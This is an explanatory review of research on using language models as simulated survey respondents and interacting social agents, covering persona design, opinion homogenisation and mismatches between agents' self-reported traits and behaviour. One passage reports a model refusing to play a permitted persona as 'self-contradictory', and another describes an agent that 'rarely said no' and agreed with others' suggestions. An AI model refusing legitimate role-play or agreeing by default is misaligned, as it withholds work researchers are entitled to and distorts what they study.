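# Homogeneous Opinions and Trait-Inconsistent Behaviour in Simulated People Built from Language Models

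## How people are simulated with language models, and two ways it fails

Social scientists have begun to use language models, the programs behind chatbots, as stand-ins for human participants. A researcher writes a short description of a person, places it before a survey question, and records the model's output as that person's answer. *Out of One, Many* (2022) named this procedure "silicon sampling". Later projects gave the simulated people memories and let them talk to each other and make decisions. These simulations have two recurring faults. The simulated people hold a narrower range of opinions than real people do, and the range narrows further when they talk to each other. They also act in ways that their own questionnaire answers do not predict.

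### Building a simulated person

In this field, an agent is one running copy of a language model that has a profile, receives messages, and writes replies or makes choices. The profile, or persona, is text that describes who the agent is, and it can be very short. *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?* (Mooney, Woldense and colleagues, 2025) uses a two-sentence template. One filled-in copy describes a man in his twenties from an urban part of the Midwest whose education ended at "Some High School". Combining four regions, five age groups, two genders, four degrees of urbanicity and six levels of schooling gives 960 personas. Each has five versions, one neutral and four with a mild or strong push for or against the topic, which makes 4,800 agents per topic.

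Other personas read more like character sketches. In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) populated a small virtual town, Smallville, with 25 agents and wrote a paragraph describing each. One agent, John Lin, runs a pharmacy, has a wife who teaches at a college and a son who studies music theory, and likes to discuss local politics with a colleague. In *Towards a Design Guideline for RPA Evaluation*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) reviewed 122 papers on role-playing agents and sorted the contents of personas into six categories: demographic facts, psychological traits, beliefs and values, skills, past activity, and social relationships. The personas ranged in length from a single sentence to the record of a two-hour interview.

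In all these cases, the persona is only text in the prompt, and the model's parameters don't change. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) contrasts these prompt-based methods with training-based ones, which change the parameters to fit a person or group.

A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so whatever an agent is to remember has to go back into the prompt. For a short conversation the program simply pastes in the earlier messages. Smallville ran for two simulated days and produced far too much text for that. Park and colleagues therefore stored every event as a sentence in a log, the memory stream, and scored each entry whenever an agent had to act:

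score = recency + importance + relevance

Recency decays by a factor of 0.995 for every game hour since the program last retrieved the entry, so a memory left alone for a day keeps about 89% of its recency score. Importance is a number from 1 to 10 that the model assigns. For example, tidying a room got a 2 and asking out a crush got an 8. Relevance measures how close the entry is in meaning to the present situation. The program rescales all three scores from 0 to 1, adds them, and puts the top entries into the prompt. From time to time, it also prompts the model to draw general conclusions from recent entries and stores these as memories. The description of the character goes into every prompt, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

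Agents also influence each other through their prompts. In the conversations that Mooney and colleagues staged, one agent opens with a question, such as whether taxes help to meet the needs of society. That question is included in the second agent's prompt, and the two alternate for up to five turns each. Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, built a social network. At each step a random 30% of the agents become active, and each active agent receives a recap of its own recent activity and the replies to it, a one-line reminder of its persona, and a feed of other agents' posts. Social influence in such a system means that one agent's text is in another's prompt, and the second agent's next output differs from what it would have been without that text. When a study reports that an agent changed its mind, it has recorded a change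 in a number or a sentence.

### One model, many personas

The agents in a simulation are usually all copies of one model. All the agents in Smallville ran on gpt-3.5-turbo, and Roytburg and Ippolito report that most behaviour-oriented studies still give every agent the same base model. Unlike human participants, who each have their own brain and life history, these agents share one set of parameters. They differ only in a few sentences of persona, whatever has accumulated in memory, and some randomness in the choice of words.

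*Out of One, Many* made the original case for silicon sampling. It argued that a language model contains many biases, one for each social group whose writing it has absorbed, and that a suitable persona is enough to bring out the right one. It called a close match between a model's patterns of attitudes and those of the real groups "algorithmic fidelity". *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) is more doubtful. It argues that personas vary the input but do not by themselves ensure lasting differences in behaviour, and that pushing harder for distinct roles can produce caricatures. Roytburg and Ippolito provide some indirect evidence on how much a persona affects behaviour. When they mixed four different models in one network, the model behind an agent explained 31.7% of the variance in how many comments its posts drew, and the persona explained 5.6%. Comment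 counts measure attention received, however, and the results for opinions could differ.

The shared model starts as a base model, which has learned only to predict the next piece of text. In the standard example, given in *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026), a base model prompted for the capital of France may respond with a question about the capital of Germany, because questions often come in lists. Further training, called post-training, turns the base model into an assistant that follows instructions. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, divides post-training into two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good responses to instructions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank alternative answers, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and training adjusts the language model so that answers the second model scores highly become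 more probable.

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe pre-training as teaching a model to simulate many characters, and post-training as selecting and refining one of them, the Assistant. If this is right, post-training has tuned the model towards a helpful, agreeable character before anyone asks it to simulate an elderly farmer, and the simulated farmer may keep some of that character's traits.

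Park and colleagues saw something similar in Smallville. Isabella, the agent planning a Valentine's Day party, "rarely said no" to other agents' suggestions, even though they had little to do with her persona. These included a Shakespeare reading and a professional networking event. When later asked whether she liked English literature, she said she was very interested in it. Park and colleagues suspected that post-training was the cause but did not test this.

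### Scoring opinions and traits

Researchers compare agents with people by coding their stances as numbers. A stance is an agent's position on one question, from strongly against to strongly for. Mooney and colleagues, for example, asked each agent how far it agreed with a statement such as "Taxes help to meet the needs of society", with 1 for absolute disagreement and 5 for absolute agreement. The mean of a group's stances locates its centre, and the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, measures its spread. A group in perfect agreement has a variance of 0. On a five-point scale the largest possible variance is 4, when half the group answers 1 and half answers 5.

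A self-report is an agent's set of answers about its own traits, opinions or intentions. Researchers usually measure traits with a Big Five questionnaire, which covers openness (curiosity and a taste for new ideas), conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (proneness to worry and low mood). EMERGE's *Big Five Inventory-2-Short Form (BFI-2-S)* gives a version with 30 statements, six per trait, each answered from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). Three of the six openness statements describe an open person, such as "Is original, comes up with new ideas", and the other three describe the opposite, such as "Has little creativity". The scorer reverses the answers to those three by subtracting each from 6.

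Suppose an agent answers 4, 5 and 4 to the first three statements and 2, 1 and 2 to the others, which are reverse-scored. The reversed answers become 4, 5 and 4, so the total is 26 on a scale from 6 to 30. An agent that answers 4 to everything gets 12 from the first three and 6 from the reversed ones, for a total of 18, the midpoint of the scale. The reversed statements are included so that a respondent who agrees with every statement does not get a high score.

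Researchers sometimes adapt a trait to their purpose. Mooney and colleagues measured "openness" with nine yes-or-no questions about being swayed by others, such as whether the person often second-guesses a choice after hearing someone else's opinion. This is narrower than openness in the Big Five, which also covers interest in art and abstract ideas.

### The hope of replacing participants

According to *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026), advocates expect simulated respondents to provide answers almost at once and at low cost, to complete questionnaires of any length because they do not tire, and to give researchers access to elites, small minorities and even people of the past. Mooney and colleagues use the term "substitution thesis" for the idea that agents which can emulate people may take their place in research. The thesis has some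 support, including agents built from long interviews that reproduce much of what the interviewees answered. But Park and colleagues, whose simulated town did much to popularise such agents, wrote that the agents should never be a substitute for real human input in studies.

Most of the support for these simulations comes from what Hullman and colleagues call "validate-then-simulate". The researcher shows that agents reproduce a known human result, then uses them where no human data exist. But agents that match people in one setting can still be systematically wrong in another, and the match may be weak evidence even in the first. Hullman and colleagues cite work by Cui and colleagues, who reran 156 published experiments on language models and reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects. The models also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects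 that had not been significant in people, so they could have matched many of the significant ones without simulating people accurately.

Synthetic respondents can also match real people on group averages while differing from them in ways that only individual-level comparisons reveal. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built one synthetic respondent from the attributes of each of 14,000 real respondents to the European Social Survey, then compared answers to 15 attitude questions. The synthetic answers from their two models correlated 0.59 and 0.55 with the estimated average answer of people who share the profile. Real people's own answers correlated only 0.44 with that average, so the models were more typical of each profile than its actual members. The models' answers correlated only 0.28 and 0.26 with those of the particular person whose attributes they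 had received. These last figures are better than they look, since even a perfect forecast of the profile average would reach only about 0.44.

To substitute for a human participant, an agent must do more than answer single questions well. A human participant is useful over a whole study because what someone reports in a survey on Monday helps predict how that person will argue on Tuesday. Mooney and colleagues use the term behavioural coherence for this property, meaning that an agent's conduct follows from its own self-report as models of human behaviour predict. An agent's survey answer and its later conversation could each be plausible and still contradict each other.

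### Two separate failures

A made-up example shows how one failure can occur without the other. Ten people state their stance on a tax, from 1 to 5, and fill in a questionnaire on how open they are to persuasion. Five score high and five score low. All ten then read the same argument, and the researcher records who changes position. Two groups of ten agents go through the same procedure.

| | Stances before reading | Mean | Variance | Changed, high openness | Changed, low openness |
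|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Agents, group A | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 0 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Agents, group B | 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

In all three groups, the mean stance is 3 and six of ten members change position. Everyone in Group A holds the same opinion, yet their openness scores predict their behaviour just as they do in the human group. Group B has exactly the same spread of opinion as the human group, but its members' openness scores don't predict who will change position.

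Group A shows the first failure, which is too little difference between agents. Agents with different personas can give nearly the same answers from the start, which is called persona collapse. The variance of their stances can also fall during discussion, which is called opinion homogenisation. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, describe the typical agent as an "average persona". They illustrate this with a number-choosing game in which GPT-4 favoured the same popular numbers as human players (33, 50 and 66) but picked less popular numbers far less often than people did. Of the 21 simulation studies they reviewed, most made some comparison with real data, but fewer than half explicitly assessed variance.

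A model whose answers vary too little may still have accurate information about how they should be distributed. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model gave the correct split of 70% to 30% when asked to describe a distribution in a single reply, but returned the same answer in all 200 calls when asked to draw one answer per call. Silicon sampling treats each call as one draw from a population, so it depends on the model's ability to sample.

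Group B shows the second failure, a mismatch between what an agent says and what it does. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) compared models' questionnaire scores with their behaviour in psychological tasks and found a weak link. Mooney and colleagues looked for the link in conversations between agents.

Fixing one failure can leave the other in place. A researcher could match group A's variance to that of humans by adding random numbers to the stances, but would learn nothing new about how any agent behaves. The first failure can also hide the second. If all ten agents had reported the same openness score, a researcher couldn't use that group to test whether self-reported openness predicts anything, because there would be no high and low scorers to compare.

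## Survey evidence: agents questioned alone vary less than people

The simplest check on a simulated population is to survey the agents separately. Each agent receives a persona and a question, and answers without seeing what the others wrote. If the answers are still too similar, conversation between agents can't be the reason, so the similarity must come from the model, the personas or how the researcher asked the question.

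In 2023, one team had ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo stand in for 7,530 respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters, and rate groups such as Muslims, immigrants and Republicans from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). For every group, the simulated average fell within one standard deviation of the human average, but the ratings varied less than human ratings did, especially for racial and religious groups. The simulation also exaggerated differences between groups. Simulated Democrats liked liberals more, and conservatives less, than real Democrats did, often by 10 to 20 points. In a later review of simulation studies, Wu and colleagues found that most of those that measured variance reported less of it than in human populations.

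### The shape of a simulated population

A population can look varied on each question and still contain only two kinds of people, half answering 5 to everything and half answering 1. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, therefore looked at many answers together. They drew 2,000 random combinations of 26 attributes, including age, country, social class, hobbies, criminal record and the Big Five traits. They removed 856 that were incomplete or contradictory, such as a five-year-old accountant, which left 1,144 personas. Eight models each answered a 44-statement Big Five questionnaire as every persona. The researchers compared the results with those of 2,058 Americans who had answered the same statements.

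Each respondent's 44 answers define a point in a 44-dimensional space, where respondents with similar answers lie close together. Three measures describe the resulting cloud of points.

Coverage is the share of real people who have an agent close to them. Around each person, Xiao and colleagues draw a ball that reaches as far as that person's k-th nearest fellow human. They then count the balls that contain at least one agent:

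coverage = (number of people h with d(h) ≤ r_k(h)) / (number of people)

Here d(h) is the distance from person h to the nearest agent, and r_k(h) is the distance from h to the k-th nearest other person.

Uniformity, also called the Hopkins statistic, measures whether the agents form clumps. It uses two totals, A and P. A is the sum of the distances from each of m agents to its nearest fellow agent. P is the sum of the distances from each of m random points, scattered over the region the agents occupy, to the nearest agent.

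uniformity = P / (P + A)

If the agents are scattered at random, A and P are about equal and the value is near 0.5. If the agents are spaced like a grid, the value falls towards 0. If they are clumped, every agent has a very close neighbour while most of the random points land in empty gaps, so the value rises towards 1. A high value is therefore a bad sign, despite the name.

Complexity estimates the number of independent directions in which respondents differ. Take one respondent and the distances r_1, r_2 and so on up to r_k to the k nearest others:

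complexity = −1 / (average of log(r_i / r_k), for i from 1 to k − 1)

Doubling the radius around a point takes in twice as many neighbours on a line, four times as many on a flat surface, and 2^d times as many in d dimensions. With many dimensions, most neighbours therefore lie almost as far away as the k-th one, so the ratios are close to 1, their logarithms are close to 0, and the result is large. The human respondents' value of 14.4 corresponds to neighbours typically at 93% of the distance to the k-th, and a value of 5 to about 82%.

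The table gives the personality questionnaire results. Its last two columns show how well agents' scores followed the trait levels in their personas (ρ, where 1 is a perfect ranking) and how far apart the scores of high-trait and low-trait personas were (d, in standard deviations).

| Population | Coverage | Uniformity | Complexity | ρ | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 | – | – |
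| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 | 0.81 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 | 0.94 | 13.7 |
| CoSER-Qwen-32B | 0.56 | 0.72 | 4.6 | 0.92 | 9.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 | 0.92 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.44 | 0.68 | 5.8 | 0.92 | 7.7 |
| HER-32B | 0.38 | 0.65 | 6.8 | 0.93 | 11.0 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 | 0.80 | 4.1 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 | 0.41 | 1.1 |

No model comes near the human population on all three measures. Qwen3-4B does best on coverage, as 80% of people have an agent near them, but its complexity is half the human value. Agents can be close to many people without reproducing the ways in which those people differ. CoSER-Llama-8B, one of four models built for role-play, gave the neutral answer 3 in 83.7% of cases. MiniMax-M2-Her, another of the four, would rank first on a score that rewarded variety alone, because its agents are evenly spread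 and more complex than people. However, they come near only 6% of people.

Xiao and colleagues repeated the measurements with 50 to 1,100 personas and found that larger samples didn't close the gap between models and people. The human figures levelled off quickly, while the models' coverage and complexity rose slowly and stayed far below them. A researcher who finds too little variety among 500 agents can't expect to fix it by running 5,000.

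Closer obedience to the persona did not make agents vary as much as people either. The five models with ρ above 0.9 all put their high-trait and low-trait personas more than 6 standard deviations apart. Xiao and colleagues compare this with differences between human groups, which usually range from 0.1 to 0.5. That comparison is a little unfair, since these personas were designed to differ in the trait that the questionnaire measures. A fairer one would use people from the top and bottom thirds of a trait, whose averages would lie about 4 standard deviations apart if the trait follows a bell curve. The five models exceed that too. Qwen3-32B ranks the personas almost perfectly, but it does so by turning each into an extreme case. Its two groups were 13.7 standard deviations apart, and because scores run only from 1 to 5, the standard deviation within each group must have been about 0.3 of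 a point or less.

The personas may account for some of the clumping, since they give each trait only three levels (low, neutral or high). But Qwen3-32B's answers also formed separate clusters when it played the profiles of the 2,058 Americans. Another weakness is that the comparison group is entirely American, while the personas come from several countries. Xiao and colleagues argue that this makes their estimate conservative, because the world's population would be harder to cover than one country's. That is plausible, though some of the low coverage could also reflect real differences between countries.

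The results also change with the task, so a good result on one questionnaire doesn't guarantee a good result on another. The same agents judged 131 moral dilemmas on a five-point scale. CoSER-Llama-8B, which had used little of the personality scale, spread its answers as widely as if it had used 4.27 of the five options equally often. Qwen3-4B, which had the highest coverage on the personality scale, used the equivalent of 1.20 options, and all its personas gave the same answer on 17 of the dilemmas. Xiao and colleagues had no human answers to the dilemmas, so we can't tell from their data how much the answers should have varied.

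On average, 89% of the agents' free-text self-introductions stated the persona's gender and 86% its country, but only 30% stated its age and 23% its social class. The models also refused to play some personas. HER-32B refused to be a neurotic, disagreeable accountant on the grounds that the profile contradicted itself.

### Tests on the models of 2026

Most of these eight models are small and open, and none is a leading commercial system. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) tested whether the best models do better, using OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol and two open models on US surveys about subjects such as climate, taxes and veterans' care. Each persona included a real respondent's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology.

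GPT-6.1-Sol produced the most distorted simulated public of the three. Within each party, the standard deviation of its answers was 0.41 of the human figure, so the variance was about a sixth of that in people. The gap between Democrats and Republicans was 2.2 times as wide as in people, and answers on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' care, were 4.6 times as correlated. Two samples of real people, compared in the same way, differed by less than 10% on all three measures. The open models had the same faults to a lesser degree, with within-party standard deviations between 0.56 and 0.91 of the human value.

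The comparison between models is slightly uneven because GPT-6.1-Sol answered all the questions for a persona in one call, while the open models answered them one at a time. Answering questions together may make the answers more consistent. GPT-6.1-Sol also took only one of the three surveys. Still, nothing here suggests that a stronger model fixes the problem.

Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, found a similar lack of variety among simulated South Koreans whose personas did not include party labels. They gave 640 personas eight two-option policy questions from national surveys. On one question, 61% of real respondents put flexible work for parents ahead of higher parental-leave pay, as did more than 99% of the GPT-6-sol agents. On a housing question, the figures were 53% and 98%. Across the eight questions, the agents' shares differed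 from the human ones by an average of 31 percentage points. The average error for all six models in the study was between 23 and 31 points, and GPT-6-sol was no closer than the much older GPT-4.1-mini. The 2023 finding that averages come out about right therefore does not hold everywhere.

A choice between two positions could exaggerate the agreement, so Jang and colleagues also used three of the original questions, where respondents pick a first and second choice from eight or nine options. Two real people of the same sex, age band, education and region picked the same pair 4% to 8% of the time. Two GPT-6-sol agents with matching demographics did so 46% to 47% of the time. Jang and colleagues connect such results with Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025), who warned that language models standing in for people can flatten identity groups by portraying their members as alike. The GPT-6-sol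 agents also reproduced differences between groups poorly. In 110 comparisons where the survey showed one group favouring a position more than another, the agents got the direction right in 49 and reversed it in 51.

Suchecki and Florès help explain how an agent population can have nearly the right variance and still be wrong. Each of their synthetic Europeans had a real counterpart with the same 31 attributes, so the researchers could split the variance of the answers into the part the attributes predict and the remainder. The table gives both parts as fractions of the total human variance, averaged over 15 questions.

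| | Predicted by the persona | Remainder | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.192 | 0.808 | 1.000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.617 | 0.255 | 0.872 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.468 | 0.147 | 0.615 |

Gemini's total variance is respectable, but most of it comes from differences between profiles, whereas most human variance is disagreement among people whose profiles would predict the same answer. Human answers to the 15 questions varied along the equivalent of nearly ten independent dimensions, compared with about five for each model's answers.

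The models' answers also depend on few attributes at a time. Suchecki and Florès found that the attribute closest in meaning to the question tends to dominate the answer. When they hid the leading attribute from GPT-5-mini, the second-ranked one became dominant for 13 of the 15 questions. This may explain why the other studies seem to conflict. In the US surveys, party explained up to 7.6 times as much of the variance as it does in people, but in Xiao and colleagues' moral dilemmas, political ideology explained at most 0.5%. A party label is much closer in meaning to a question about taxes than to a quarrel between two people. The dilemma prompt also told each agent to judge as an impartial observer, which may have weakened the effect of every part of the persona.

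### Stating a distribution and drawing from it

The evidence so far fits two explanations. The models may represent disagreement among people poorly, or they may represent it fairly well but fail to reproduce it when they answer as one persona at a time. To separate the two, *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (Özkan, 2026) used two methods to get a population's answers from the same model. In the first, the model was given a scenario with several options and estimated, in a single reply, the percentage of the population that would choose each. In the second, 40 agents with profiles from the Turkish part of the World Values Survey each chose an option, and Özkan pooled their choices. He ran both methods on four scenarios, five times each.

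The most popular option received 36% of the population on average in the stated distributions, but 69% among the separate agents. Entropy, which is highest when choices divide evenly among many options, fell from 1.46 to 0.77, roughly the change from an even split among about four options to an even split between two. The main model was Qwen3.6-35B, an open model, and a second model, GLM-5.2, showed the same pattern. Choices were most concentrated in scenarios with one sensible answer, but they were also concentrated in matters of taste. On one food preference, 96% of the agents chose the same option.

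Suppose 60% of every kind of person favours a policy. If a thousand agents each give the most likely answer for their persona, all of them say yes, whatever their age or job. Each answer is a reasonable guess on its own, but no agent sees the others' answers, so none can adjust for the missing noes. When the model states the whole distribution at once, its answer includes the 40% who disagree. The experiment with the 70–30 split, described earlier, showed the same difference between the two methods.

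*Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (Doudkin, 2026) reports an especially stark lack of variation. Doudkin, of the company Minds AI Labs, gave panels of up to 500 personas questions on which respondents tick every option that applies. The main analysis covered 128 pairings of an option with a model, and in 66 of them no persona ticked the option. With two of five models, no simulated American had visited an emergency room, against 22% of real respondents. When the same personas instead estimated the probability that they would tick each option, none of the 128 averages was zero, but this result is weaker than it looks because an average of probabilities is zero only if every one of them is. The panels were also less varied than their size suggests, since four demographic attributes gave only 57 to 120 distinct prompts. But the options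 that no persona ticked included common experiences and opinions, and removing an instruction to answer as is "typical and plausible" from the prompt did not change their number.

Raising the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, doesn't supply the missing disagreement. At temperature 0 the model gives its most probable answer, and higher settings let less probable ones through. Jang and colleagues ran their main survey at 0, which favours uniform answers, but at 1 the average gap from the human shares was still 31 points. With Qwen, Bang and colleagues could weaken the excessive correlations by raising the temperature further, but the agents then gave different answers when asked twice, whereas real variety comes from stable differences between people. The agents' consistency, measured by how well one answer predicted the next, fell to between 33%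 and 59% of that of real people questioned ten days apart. That range also covers agents given backstories or told to avoid stereotypes.

Özkan's main comparison is between two outputs of one model, so it shows that they disagree but not that the stated distribution is correct. In all three models he tried, stated distributions were closer to real Turkish survey answers than one-at-a-time answers were, but they were too spread out. Their standard deviation was between 1.26 and 1.37 times the human value, compared with about half the human value for one-at-a-time answers. Some of the accuracy may also come from memory. For a past Turkish election, changing about 5 votes in 100 would make the model's stated result match the official one, and Özkan attributes this closeness to recall of a well-known event. The separate agents gave the largest party 88% of the vote, although it had won 42.6%.

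Polls newer than the models give a cleaner measure of what the models can state. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, had sixteen models estimate the share of a population choosing each option, and expressed their accuracy in interviews. A model is worth r respondents if its squared error equals the average squared error of a random sample of r people:

r = V / G

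V is the sampling variance of a single respondent's answer, and G is the model's mean squared error. On 961 older survey questions, the two best models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, were worth 23 and 21 respondents. On 250 questions from polls taken in October and November 2026, after the models' training, the range was 7 to 49. For a question that splits people 60 to 40, a sample of 23 typically misses by about 10 percentage points, so the models' information about public opinion is usable but rough. Having a model play sixteen personas and pooling their answers did not consistently beat the direct estimate. In Doudkin's comparison, on the same kind of tick-all questions, the panels missed the published shares by 12.4 points on average, while a direct question with no persona missed by 6.3.

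### Richer personas

In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) found that adding attributes to personas, which should have made them more distinct, made the models' internal representations of them more alike. They began with age and gender alone and added attributes step by step, including education, decision style and background. At each step they recorded the model's internal activations while it answered a fixed set of questions, averaged them into one vector per persona, and measured the average distance between personas. The distance fell from 14.38 to 5.90 in a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and by more than half in two other models. They call this "persona manifold collapse".

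Prompt length doesn't seem to be the cause. When Bhattacharyya and colleagues kept the attributes fixed and lengthened the description to over 2,000 tokens (word fragments), the distances rose and fell without a steady trend. Political identity and income often made results worse in combination, while education and gender did relatively little harm.

The evidence linking distances between activations to opinions and behaviour is weaker. Bhattacharyya and colleagues took pairs of human groups that disagree strongly and checked whether the matching personas also disagreed. The correlations ranged from −0.37 to 0.30, but selecting only strongly divided pairs leaves little variation in the human disagreement, which tends to weaken any correlation. In another test, agents predicted whether companies' social media posts would draw high or low engagement. Personas with only an age and a gender were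 right 61.8% of the time, while those with detailed customer profiles were right 50.7% to 52.7% of the time. Because the researchers averaged the agents' predictions, these accuracy figures provide little evidence of how much the agents differed.

The source of the extra detail seems to matter a lot. In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) built four types of persona. The first used only age, sex, race and state from census data. For the second, a model added facts such as income and occupation. For the third, it also added opinions and habits, and for the fourth, it wrote a free-form description of the person. They generated about a million personas with six open models and had them vote in simulated US presidential elections.

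The census personas came closest to the real results. The simulated electorate moved further left as more model-written text was added, until every state voted Democratic in the 2024 simulation. The 2016 and 2020 simulations also moved left, although the models had probably seen those results in training. On consumer questions, the more detailed personas increasingly preferred an expensive, environmentally friendly car to a cheaper one. The added text makes each persona look more individual but makes the population more one-sided, because the model's tendencies affect both the biography and the answer.

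Model-written detail seldom helps, though it doesn't always do harm. In Jang and colleagues' Korean survey, the average error was 41 points with no persona, 30 with four demographic attributes, and 31 when a full life story was added to them. Özkan found that backstories lowered the match with Turkish survey answers by 10 to 11 points and reduced the standard deviation to between 0.20 and 0.37 of the human value.

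Detail from real people has worked better. Suchecki and Florès cite 19 preregistered studies by Peng and colleagues, who built agents from extensive data on particular individuals. The richer data helped the agents differ from one another in the right directions, but their answers correlated only about 0.2 with those of the people they were copying and still varied less than those people's answers did.

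## Group experiments: agents that talk to each other lose disagreement

Researchers who study rumours, protests or elections need simulated people who react to each other, so they let groups of agents exchange messages. The agents start with whatever differences of opinion their personas produce, or with opposing opinions assigned by the researcher. In most experiments so far, conversation has removed much of that disagreement.

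### An early experiment with right and wrong answers

In *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents*, Chuang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) gave ten gpt-3.5-turbo agents different names, ages, jobs and political leanings. Each agent also started with an opinion on a claim, from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement), with two agents at each of the five points. In each of 100 steps, a program picked two agents at random. One wrote a tweet about the claim, and the other read it and described its reaction. A separate model then converted that reaction into a number.

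All 15 topics had a known answer, and each came in a true and a false version. For global warming, one version stated that it is real and the other that it is a conspiracy by governments. The researchers also used a weak and a strong instruction to vary how stubborn the agents were. Under the weak one, an agent was to be "more likely to believe information that supports your beliefs". Under the strong one, it was to believe only such information and dismiss everything else. Every group started with a mean opinion of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.49.

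| Claim | Instruction to favour confirming evidence | Final mean | Final standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | None | −1.33 | 0.60 |
| False | Weak | −0.96 | 0.87 |
| False | Strong | −0.90 | 1.24 |
| True | None | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| True | Weak | 0.56 | 0.95 |
| True | Strong | −0.10 | 1.52 |

Without the instruction, the agents moved towards the scientific consensus whatever their personas, and the spread of their opinions fell by more than half. On false scientific claims, the final mean was −1.70 and the standard deviation only 0.27, so almost no agents still doubted the consensus. Chuang and colleagues conclude that the model's bias towards accurate information makes such agents poor stand-ins for people who resist facts.

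However, a pull towards the truth may not fully explain the results. On its own, it should have made the agents accept true claims about as firmly, on average, as they rejected false ones, but they rejected the false ones much more firmly. Every claim began with the words "Theory XYZ claims that", which may have made even the true ones sound doubtful.

The strong instruction kept the groups divided, but the agents seem mostly to have kept the opinions the researchers had assigned them. On true claims, the spread of opinion was almost exactly the same at the end as at the start. A single sentence in the prompt can therefore determine whether a simulated public agrees or stays split, and the researcher has to know in advance which outcome is realistic.

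### The same agents with and without company

Agents may agree on a question with a correct answer simply because the model knows the answer. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (Fadel, Fahs and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses four contested questions: whether to protect abortion broadly, put environmental goals ahead of growth, increase immigration, and move a country's politics to the left. It also checks how much agents' opinions change when no other agents are present.

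Each population had 25 agents, all running on the same model (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B or Qwen2.5-7B). Each persona had a role, such as nurse, factory worker or retiree, and a starting stance on a seven-point scale from −1 (strongly against) to +1 (strongly for). Four agents started at each of the six non-neutral points and one at neutral, so neither side had an advantage. Thirteen agents also received the sentence about favouring confirming evidence, in nearly the same words as the weak instruction in the 2023 experiment.

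In round 1, each agent wrote two or three sentences without seeing anyone else's. In each of the next nine rounds, it saw its own previous text and those of its neighbours in the network, but not the neighbours' roles or stance labels, and then wrote again. A different model, Gemma-2-9B, rated every text on the seven-point scale. On 1,473 texts that a human had also labelled, its rating matched the human's 62% of the time and was within one step 92.5% of the time.

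In the solo runs, which served as the control, the same agents started from the same round-1 texts and also wrote for ten rounds, but each saw only its own earlier text. Three models, four topics and three random seeds gave 36 combinations. Fadel and colleagues ran each combination once solo and once on each of three networks, for 36 solo runs and 108 group runs.

Fadel and colleagues measured disagreement by the variance of the 25 stances, which can't exceed 1 on this scale. The loss beyond solo compares a group with its own control at round 10:

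loss beyond solo = final variance of the solo run − final variance of the group run

A positive value means that the agents ended closer together in a group than alone. Average variance in round 1 was 0.573 in every condition.

| Condition | Neighbours per agent | Final variance | Average loss | Loss beyond solo | Groups below their solo run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solo | 0 | 0.324 | 44% | – | – |
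| Small world | 6 | 0.165 | 70% | 0.159 | 31 of 36 |
| Two blocks | 6.4 to 7.1 | 0.097 | 82% | 0.227 | 33 of 36 |
| Fully connected | 24 | 0.075 | 86% | 0.249 | 34 of 36 |

Groups ended with less variance than their solo runs in 98 of 108 cases. Using the stances that the agents themselves declared gives the same count, so the result doesn't depend on the scoring model. In four of the ten exceptions, the difference in variance was within 0.04 of zero.

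But the agents also lost 44% of their variance when they had nobody to talk to. Average variance fell by 0.498 in the fully connected network and by 0.249 in the solo runs. Without the solo runs as a control, a researcher would have attributed the whole drop to conversation, about twice the loss it added.

All of the loss in solo runs came between rounds 1 and 2, when average variance dropped from 0.573 to 0.315. Variance then stayed between 0.31 and 0.33. The prompt may have caused some of this drop, because it told agents only in round 1 to match the strength of their wording to their assigned stance. Agents told to "argue forcefully and make no concessions" could soften after that, although the prompt still reminded them of their starting belief in every round. Fadel and colleagues didn't run a version without the round-1 instruction, so the 44% loss may not carry over to other set-ups.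 The instruction is less likely to explain the additional loss in group runs, since solo and group runs both used it.

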